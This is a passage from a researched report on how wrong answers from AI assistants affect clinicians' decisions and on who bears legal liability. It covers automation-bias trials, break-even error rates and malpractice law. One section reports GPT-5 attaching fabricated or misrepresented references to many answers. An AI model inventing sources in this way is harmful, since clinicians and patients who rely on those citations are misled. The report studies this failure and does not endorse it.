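This account is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it with clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* found no studies that directly tested whether fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. Evidence on hallucinations in medicine is thin in general. Only five of the 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review published in November 2026, were empirical studies or evaluations of models. In *But it sounded confident*, which appears to have tested members of the public, people largely agreed about accurate chatbot advice, but they rejected inaccurate advice in some scenarios and often accepted it in others.

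Omissions are particularly hard to notice in fluent text. A reader might question a false statement, but a smooth summary that leaves out a drug allergy has no visible gap. In Asgari's study, the omission rate was 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. To find an omission, the doctor has to compare the text with the patient's record or already know what it should contain.

References can replace some of the lost cues. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* examined the references for all 44 of GPT-5's wrong answers and for 44 of its 159 correct ones. It found fabricated or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. A bad reference, like a colleague's hesitation, is therefore a warning that the answer may be wrong.

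If the 44 correct answers were typical of all 159, an answer with a bad reference had about a 46% chance of being wrong, compared with about 14% for an answer with sound references and 22% for all answers. Following the links is therefore useful, but it would still miss some wrong answers.

A doctor could also ask a second assistant. If the two disagree, the doctor has good reason to look further, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they were trained on overlapping text. A second assistant may therefore be least useful on the hardest questions, where the doctor most needs a check.

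## What do wrong answers do to clinical decisions?

In tests, clinicians miss most of the errors in AI answers, but a missed error does harm only if it changes what the clinician does. Several experiments have therefore given clinicians wrong advice and measured their decisions, and most found that the decisions got worse. It is less clear whether wrong advice from AI does more damage than wrong advice from other sources, or whether the damage outweighs the benefit of correct answers.

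According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in aviation and similar work has found that people act on automated systems' wrong advice and overlook problems the systems fail to flag, two forms of automation bias. Medicine had examples well before chat-format assistants. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

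### Three wrong answers out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports the most direct test of wrong chatbot advice, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

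In a trial run by the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), half the physicians received a model's six recommendations unchanged, and the other half received them with errors inserted into three. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

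An earlier registration, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), set out the marking scheme. Physicians earned points for their reasoning as well as their diagnoses, as in the first trial by Goh and colleagues. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
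| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap comes from the other three, where physicians in the second group would have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time instead of 90.5%. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points among those who did.

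The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell from it whether training doctors to use AI critically works. The course may have prevented an even bigger drop.

A more serious limit is that every physician in the trial had access to AI. The comparison group received error-free advice, which can't be guaranteed with any real assistant. The trial therefore measures how much worse physicians do when wrong advice replaces right advice. It cannot show whether they would have done better with no assistant. Also, an assistant that errs in half of all cases is probably much worse than the ones doctors use now.

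### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any inaccurate information has this effect, whatever its source. If they are right, a doctor who gets a wrong gentamicin dose from a pharmacist is as likely to prescribe it as one who gets it from a chatbot, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for ordinary trust in advice. The trial can't show whether they are right, because nobody in it received the same errors from a person or a textbook.

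In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists diagnosed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but the label made no significant difference to how well either group diagnosed.

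This is good evidence for the reply, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* adds some more. In that experiment, physicians decided how many doses of a drug to give to patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians who liked AI or considered the system reliable were no more affected than the others. The mistake may therefore come less from faith in machines than from a general tendency to use whatever information is given.

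However, Gaube and colleagues kept the wording the same under both labels. Their experiment shows that calling advice "AI" does not make it more dangerous, but they did not test whether a language model's fluent paragraphs are more persuasive than a colleague's brief remark. The label may also matter sometimes. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when the advice was marked on the X-ray and they believed it came from an AI system. All the advice in that study was correct, so it is unclear whether they would also have been more likely to believe wrong advice.

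Some of the most dramatic evidence for automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But the experiment didn't test whether radiologists would have trusted a human colleague just as much after ten correct suggestions in a row, so the effect may not be specific to automation.

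Researchers could separate the two readings by giving doctors the same wrong gentamicin dose under a chatbot's name or a pharmacist's, written either as a short note or as several fluent paragraphs. Another group would get no advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right if the doctors did equally badly with all four versions. If doctors did worse when the advice carried the chatbot's name, that would be automation bias in the strict sense. If they did worse with the paragraphs, under either name, fluency would be the cause. The researchers could also record which doctors opened the patient's chart before deciding. Such a trial would need far more than 44 physicians, because the researchers would have to detect differences in how much each version worsened decisions, not just whether wrong advice worsened them.

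If wrong advice does similar damage whatever its source, the sensible way to decide whether to use an assistant is to compare how often it is wrong with how often the doctor's other sources are. Even then, an assistant's advice may come earlier than a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically consult each other after reviewing a case themselves, whereas software can offer a diagnosis before the doctor has formed a view.

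A later trial by the Lahore group suggests that doctors are misled less by errors when they know which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors for three of the vignettes. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each answer, a rating and traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians would probably also respond to a warning about a colleague's advice, so this result doesn't favour either reading.

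### When the physicians should have deferred more

The same group had already tested whether access to a language model helps, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they enrolled 60 physicians with AI training, and 58 completed the study. Physicians who could use GPT-4o as well as conventional resources scored an average of 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

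This benefit is far larger than the one Goh and colleagues found in the United States, where physicians had less room to improve because their median score was already 74% without GPT-4. Training may also have helped the physicians in Pakistan benefit more from the model, but neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. On average, they would have done better by copying its answers, which is the behaviour that the later trial warns against. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi said that these involved red flags (warning signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. When physicians disagree with the model, they may not be able to tell whether it has missed a red flag or is right.

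Scores from one trial are not a safe baseline for the other. Physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one, so the cases, the physicians or the way they received the advice must have differed considerably. Physicians in the later trial scored 73.3% even with errors in half their advice, while those without AI in the earlier trial scored 42.6%, but this gap does not show that a chatbot that is wrong half the time is much better than none.

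### Do explanations protect doctors?

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, its explanation could help a doctor notice the error or make the answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under a new title.

Researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI system was right about 10 of them and wrong about 2. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and adding the explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. The explanation made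 people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

The study also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. AI assistance raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 points overall, and wrong predictions barely affected it. Xu's reason, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that an expert can evaluate an explanation "against an existing body of knowledge", while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

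Experience may protect physicians from wrong AI advice, but their steady accuracy is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection.

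This protection appeared to weaken when physicians saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they got diagnoses right only when the AI did. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first increased the deferential share by 19 percentage points. This is a reason to consider workflows in which the doctor answers first, but it is far from conclusive. Each of the study's eight conditions had about 19 physicians, so 19 points is roughly four people. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information.

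The measure of deference may also count physicians who are poor at recognizing skin diseases but not especially inclined to follow the AI. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly. If the AI was wrong about two photographs, the physician would also get both wrong 0.885² = 78% of the time, and would probably count as deferential. This may partly explain why deferential physicians had done worse before they saw any AI advice.

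Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI, which could help them decide when to ask a dermatologist. But the explanations did not make them more accurate than a prediction alone did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, although the difference between having and not having an explanation was not statistically significant.

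Radiologists did better with explanations in another experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
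|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives a range where the result depended on whether the explanation was correct. Some radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it without relying on GPT-4.

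Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives were the most likely to repeat GPT-4's mistake, even though a list reminds the doctor that the first suggestion could be wrong. Step-by-step reasoning may have worked better because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan, but GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

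### Students who could barely answer the questions

Novices are particularly easy to mislead. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not started their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions like those in the American licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI explanations, and one received plausible but misleading AI explanations, often with true premises and a false conclusion.

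Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* that students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised their confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 and 1.92. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted.

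The students seem to have found the questions very hard. If each question had five options, as is common in this exam, they would have scored about 20% by guessing. The small benefit of correct explanations is also puzzling. Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted option about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong), but those given correct explanations chose the right option only 23% of the time. The correct explanations may have pointed less plainly to an answer, which would exaggerate the contrast between helpful and harmful advice. The finding that students had misplaced confidence is easier to believe. It is also more troubling, because someone who feels sure is less likely to ask a senior colleague.

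### How often can an assistant be wrong and still help?

Suppose that right answers from an assistant raise a clinician's accuracy by *G* percentage points compared with working without it, that wrong answers lower it by *L*, and that a share *e* of its answers are wrong. The average effect on accuracy is

net benefit = (1 − e) × G − e × L.

The assistant helps on balance if *e* is below G / (G + L).

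The results for lay people in the dermatology study show how this works. For written explanations, *G* was 13.4 and *L* was 21.1. With 2 wrong answers in 12, the formula gives a net benefit of 7.7 points, which is what Xu and colleagues measured. Here are the results for other error rates, assuming that *G* and *L* stay the same:

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Net benefit, prediction alone | Net benefit, prediction with written explanation |
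|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 points | 11.7 points |
| 17% (as in the study) | 4.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 25% | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |

A wrong answer lowered these users' accuracy more than a right one raised it, but they still benefited overall because right answers were five times as common. The break-even error rate was 37% for the prediction alone and 39% with the explanation. So although the written explanations did the most damage when the AI was wrong, they were still the better choice for accuracy at any error rate low enough for the AI to help.

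A break-even rate for doctors can't be calculated from the trial by Qazi and colleagues, because it compared right advice with wrong advice and so estimates only the sum *G* + *L*, at about 29 points for the top diagnosis. If most of that is *G*, doctors who get wrong advice mainly miss the benefit of right advice, and even a fairly unreliable assistant could be worthwhile, but if most of it is *L*, wrong advice leaves them much worse off than if they had never asked.

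Measuring *L* requires a comparison with clinicians working alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes one, although it tested AI predictions, not a chat-format assistant. When 259 American clinicians saw inaccurate predictions, they made significantly worse treatment decisions than they did without AI. They gave more unnecessary treatment and left more patients without treatment they needed. Withholding the inaccurate predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians were still more likely to undertreat patients, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance.

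The net benefit of AI can be modest in practice. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports how AI changed the diagnoses of inexperienced residents reading children's X-rays. With AI, the residents corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and changed a correct one to a wrong one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. They missed 100 fractures with AI and 129 without it.

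Clinicians may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received one, they did little better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this doesn't show what the doctors did when a report was wrong.

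The formula also gives every diagnosis equal weight. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy. In the dermatology study, written explanations gained about 11.2 correct diagnoses per 100 photographs and lost about 3.5. They would do more harm than good if each diagnosis lost mattered more than about three times as much as each one gained.

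*G* and *L* will probably also change as assistants improve, because each remaining error could do more damage if doctors stop watching for errors. If *L* doubled to 42.2 in the dermatology example, the break-even error rate would fall from 39% to 24%. An assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would still have a net benefit of 10.6 points, down from 11.7.

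## Who is held responsible for a decision made with AI advice?

In the United States and Britain, a clinician who acts on an assistant's answer is usually legally responsible for the outcome. The AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* warns physicians that they can be liable for clinical decisions informed by AI. However, courts have decided few such cases, and most of the law they would apply predates these assistants.

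### What the patient has to prove

Suppose the man with failing kidneys receives the 490 mg of gentamicin the assistant recommended, receives the same dose again 36 hours later, and permanently loses some of his hearing. To win a malpractice claim in the United States, he generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that the doctor fell below the standard of care, that this failure caused his injury, and that the injury did him real harm. He has to show that each is more likely than not.

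Nobody would seriously dispute the duty or the harm, so the argument about AI would mostly concern the standard of care. Expert witnesses, usually doctors in the same field, would tell the court what a competent doctor would have done. One might testify that any competent doctor would have noticed that the man's creatinine had more than doubled overnight and would have known that the usual formula fails then. The assistant's two accurate citations would then be a weak defence, because the court would be judging the dose the man received, however the doctor arrived at it.

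The patient could still lose on causation. The infection or the other drug he was taking may already have been damaging his kidneys. If he would probably have lost his hearing on the correct dose too, the doctor is not liable, even if relying on the assistant was careless.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* points out that doctors can get into trouble in opposite ways. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation could face a claim for relying on it too much. A doctor who ignores a warning that later proves accurate could face a claim for missing the chance to act on it. In the gentamicin case, a patient who came to harm might make these allegations:

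| What the assistant advises | What the doctor does | What the patient could allege |
|---|---|---|
| 490 mg every 36 hours, which is too much | Gives it | The doctor relied on the answer without checking it |
| Caution, because the kidneys are failing fast | Gives the usual dose anyway | The doctor disregarded a correct warning |
| 490 mg every 36 hours | Chooses another dose, which also does harm | The doctor had no good reason to depart from the advice |

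The legal risks of ignoring an assistant's advice and of following it are probably not equal at present. Consulting an assistant is usually optional, and a doctor who gave the standard treatment can defend it on that basis, whatever the assistant advised. It is much harder to defend abandoning the standard treatment because a chatbot suggested something else. The legally safest use of an assistant is therefore to confirm a conventional plan, which is roughly how the clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues used theirs.

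Liability could change as AI use spreads. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. KevinMD's opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that overseeing AI is already a growing part of what a prudent psychiatrist does. If most competent doctors consulted an assistant before prescribing a risky drug, a patient could allege that failing to ask was negligent.

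How much checking would a court expect? The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule of thumb for negligence in general in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent:

B < P × L,

where *P* is the probability that the precaution prevents an injury and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor's time costs $240 an hour, so that a 150-second check costs $10, and that hearing loss like this man's amounts to a loss of $500,000. The check is worth making if it would prevent such an injury more than once in 50,000 answers. For gentamicin in a patient with failing kidneys it very probably would, while for the brand name of a common drug it would not.

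Courts in malpractice cases rely mainly on expert testimony and seldom do this calculation, but it helps show how the objection about time is connected to the one about responsibility. Time pressure raises *B* because other patients are waiting. When the possible injury is serious, however, *B* would have to rise enormously before skipping the check became reasonable.

### What the medical boards expect

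In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, published principles under which the physician is ultimately responsible for decisions made with AI. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, objected that the principles create a new duty for physicians and make them solely liable for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that some liability should fall on hospital systems that buy or implement AI poorly, and he also pointed to developers.

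"Solely liable" is a stronger claim than "ultimately responsible". A board can restrict or remove a doctor's licence, but courts award damages to injured patients and can divide the amount owed among several defendants. A doctor could therefore be fully answerable to the board for a gentamicin dose but owe only part of the compensation. Ehrenfeld's worry is still understandable, because a patient's lawyer could present the boards' principles as evidence of what the profession expects.

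Doctors also have a narrower duty under federal anti-discrimination rules. According to the AMA, the final rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This is an awkward duty for a doctor who asks a chat-format assistant one question about one patient, because bias usually becomes visible only across the answers for many patients. A hospital or developer can compare those answers far more easily.

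### A licence that left the decision to doctors

A developer can use its contract with the hospital or doctor to try to settle in advance who is responsible. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court wrongful death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

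The ruling is discouraging for clinicians, since a developer can easily put the same words in the terms of a chat-format assistant. The KevinMD article accuses some companies of doing so, and of putting all the risk from their models' mistakes onto the clinician's licence. It advises investors to ask founders how they divide liability between the platform and the prescribing clinician, and argues that founders who can only point to a disclaimer have not thought about how their product might fail.

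But one ruling about heart screening does not settle the matter for chatbots, and Alabama's highest court does not bind courts in other states. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what the systems they build and release do. A patient's lawyer could also argue that the contract misdescribes the product. When an assistant answers a question about one man with "490 mg every 36 hours", it is hard to argue that the developer supplied only background information.

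Contracts can shift the cost as well as the blame. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a malpractice insurance provider, recommends that buyers take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for indemnification from the developer, proof that the developer has adequate insurance, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply to them. A large hospital system may be able to get all this, but a doctor who opens a free assistant on a phone and clicks "accept" can't negotiate the terms.

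### Will malpractice insurance cover it?

Malpractice insurance normally pays for a doctor's defence and any damages. If a policy excluded claims arising from AI use, the doctor could have to meet the gentamicin claim without cover, even though the same policy would cover a claim over the same dose copied from an outdated textbook. There is little public information about how many policies contain such exclusions.

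Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarizes a JAMA article, published before ChatGPT's release, in which Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues urged physicians to find out how their malpractice insurers cover the use of AI. A doctor who asks today would want to know about both general chatbots and hospital-approved tools, because an insurer might treat them differently. In the AMA survey of early 2026, physicians said that coverage under standard malpractice insurance would help them adopt AI, so evidently many of them do not assume they have it.

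### What mock jurors decided

Because there are few real verdicts to study, researchers have simulated them. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors malpractice cases against a radiologist who had missed something on a CT scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two of these cases. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

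Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had disagreed with the radiologist than when it had agreed. They did so 72.9% of the time when the AI had flagged a bleed the radiologist missed, and 78.7% of the time when it had flagged a missed cancer. Bettelheim does not give the rates for when the AI agreed, so these percentages don't show how large the effect was. Many people would presumably blame a radiologist who missed a fatal cancer even if no AI had been involved.

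Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also received data on the AI system's error rate. This information matters because jurors in a malpractice trial see only the case in which the AI was right. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 18 of those 20 but also flags 10% of the 980 healthy scans. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. A radiologist who sees a flag should look again, but will usually be right to conclude that the AI was wrong.

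Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. Bettelheim asks whether doctors can find the time. Bernstein also worries about "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. If every dismissed flag could become evidence, a radiologist might order a follow-up for most of the 98 healthy patients in the example above, which would be expensive and cause a lot of needless anxiety.

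Simulated cases can't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear opposing experts, often for days. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury reaches a verdict. The experiments may still be informative about settlements, because lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when they negotiate.

### From a flagged scan to a saved chat

Bernstein's cases involved AI that reads images. It examines the same scan as the radiologist, and others can judge its result right or wrong. A chat-format assistant answers the question the doctor typed, which may leave out something important, and it could answer the same question differently an hour later. A developer can also estimate how often an image reader raises false alarms, but a chat-format assistant's error rate varies so much with the question that a lawyer would struggle to find one figure to give a jury.

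The effect of a recorded disagreement probably carries over to chat assistants. If a saved chat contains the sentence "this dose may be unsafe if creatinine is rising", and the doctor gave the dose, jurors will easily believe that the doctor should have known better. The warning will look even more significant because the jurors know what happened afterwards.

A chat could be more damaging to a doctor in court than a flag on a scan because it contains much more text. Clinicians tend to look through a reply for the fact they want and skip the rest, and a lawyer could read out the part the doctor skipped. If a cautious reply lists six things to consider and a sensible doctor acts on two, the other four stay on record as suggestions the doctor didn't follow. Developers have a reason to add such cautions, which may help the company's defence but can make the doctor's harder.

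The record would also contain what the doctor typed. If the doctor entered only that morning's creatinine, anyone reading the record could see the omission, and the developer could argue that the assistant had answered the question it was given. Timestamps from the assistant and the health record might also show that the doctor placed the order eight seconds after the reply appeared.

But a saved chat can also help a careful doctor. It might show that she gave the assistant both creatinine results, asked what would happen if the kidneys were still getting worse, and rejected the first dose it suggested for a reason she typed at the time. A doctor who looked the drug up in a book usually has no such evidence of her reasoning. If double-checking reassures real jurors as it seems to reassure mock ones, a record of the check may be nearly as valuable to the doctor as the check.

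### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

The mock jurors' verdicts fit a broader argument, made by Johns Hopkins researchers in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, that clinicians are blamed for systems they do not control. In a passage quoted by Bettelheim, the researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls how the technology is used. They noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" scenario, in which physicians have to rely on opaque tools while remaining fully accountable, and reports the researchers' warning that the strain could lead to burnout and medical errors.

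*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a white paper by Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), calls a clinician in this position a "liability sink". Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip, the clinician draws liability away from people who made earlier decisions, such as what data to train the system on or whether to buy it. The paper presents the findings of Shared CAIRE, a British project on how AI decision support affects the clinicians who use it. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, is part of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims and so has an interest in the subject.

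The researchers set up mock consultations in which experienced clinicians decided whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section. Actors played the patients. Each clinician handled three cases, using three of six arrangements chosen at random: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with supporting information, information with no recommendation, and two versions in which an AI had talked to the patient beforehand. The AI was a simulated prototype, and the researchers controlled what it displayed. Other clinicians reviewed the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate.

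Afterwards the researchers asked who would be liable if the patient came to harm. Several clinicians answered "Me". One reasoned that "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". When asked to rely on the AI's statistics, another said they would not risk their registration with the General Medical Council, which doctors need to practise in the United Kingdom. The actors agreed that the clinician would be liable. By contrast, in an Alan Turing Institute survey that Lawton and colleagues cite, only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible when an AI system contributed to a wrong decision. The question may be easier to answer just after making a decision than when filling in a survey.

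Lawton's team, which included a legal specialist, concluded that the clinicians were right about the law. English courts decide negligence largely by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what the doctor did, a standard known as the Bolam test after a 1957 case. A doctor who gave the wrong dose of gentamicin would need other doctors to defend the dose, and the assistant's recommendation may not persuade them. Doctors seldom risk their own money, since NHS hospitals normally pay the damages when their employees are negligent, but the hospital can't shield them from a GMC investigation.

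An injured patient could in theory sue the developer under product liability law, which makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof that they were careless. The UK's law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive. Lawton and colleagues consider it inadequate for AI. It is doubtful, for example, whether software supplied without a physical object counts as a product under the Act. The European Union has since reformed its directive to cover software explicitly, but the reform does not apply in the UK after Brexit. A patient in France may therefore find it easier to sue an assistant's developer than a patient in England would.

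### Would information without recommendations be safer?

Lawton and colleagues recommend that, until the UK reforms its law, AI tools give clinicians information but no recommendations. The clinicians in the mock consultations generally preferred this. One liked having the risks as numbers to show the patient. Recommendations made several clinicians uneasy, particularly in borderline cases, and one who disagreed with the AI reported feeling "a lack of confidence" in the rest of the consultation.

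Another reason for the proposal is legal. If a clinician rejects a recommendation and the patient is then harmed, a lawyer will certainly ask why. The clinician doesn't face that question if no recommendation is on record.

The distinction between information and recommendations offers less protection than it seems to. In the gentamicin example, the most dangerous part of the assistant's reply was a piece of information, the estimate that the man's kidneys were clearing 43 ml a minute when the real figure was nearer 12. A doctor could look up the dose for that estimate in a table and make the same mistake. The distinction is also hard to maintain in a chat. A developer can instruct an assistant not to recommend treatments, but if the doctor asks which dose the guidelines give for a clearance of 43, the reply will amount to a recommendation.

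One of the obstetric cases shows how an AI output can mislead a clinician who has all the facts. The patient had a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean at 26 weeks, a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. The clinician knew this rule, yet could see how the AI had led her away from it. She said that a panel of experts would conclude "she was totally off put by that output", and that it would be her fault. Changing the law would move some of the cost of such a mistake to the developer, but would make the mistake less likely only if the threat of paying led the developer to improve the system.

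Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians stay liable but share liability with those who design, produce and deploy the system. They also want companies to give clinicians the training and information they need to take responsibility meaningfully, including the tool's purpose, where its makers validated it and the limits of its training data.

### Physicians who accepted the responsibility

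Other doctors seem comfortable being responsible, at least when they make the final decision. For *When AI Writes Back* (2025), Hu, Guo and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians at an academic health centre in California between April and July 2024. All had spent at least three months in a pilot of an Epic tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Most had no ethical objection to the drafts as long as a physician reviewed, edited where necessary and approved them before they were sent.

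One physician was content to have "control over what is going to be sent in my name". Another said that if a physician failed to vet a message properly, "the ethics is on the part of the physician, not the AI", and compared the AI's drafts to replies from a nurse or a resident that a physician signs off. However, a resident is also accountable for a mistake, can lose a job over it and usually learns from it. If the drafting tool's terms put all responsibility on the user, the physician alone is accountable for mistakes in its drafts.

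One of the physicians interviewed feared that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click" and let inappropriate messages reach patients. Experiments with planted errors suggest that physicians also let many faulty drafts through, which makes their sign-off a weaker safeguard than the interviews imply.

Clinicians disagreed about what to tell patients about the use of AI. Some thought a disclaimer on the message was enough, while others wanted patients to consent. A psychiatrist avoided AI drafts or removed the disclaimer for patients with "technology paranoia". Another physician expected complaints from patients who paid for a reply and then learned that AI had drafted it, even though a doctor had spent time verifying it. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, with guidance from regulators and employers. Telling the patient about the AI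 is unlikely to relieve the doctor of responsibility for the content.

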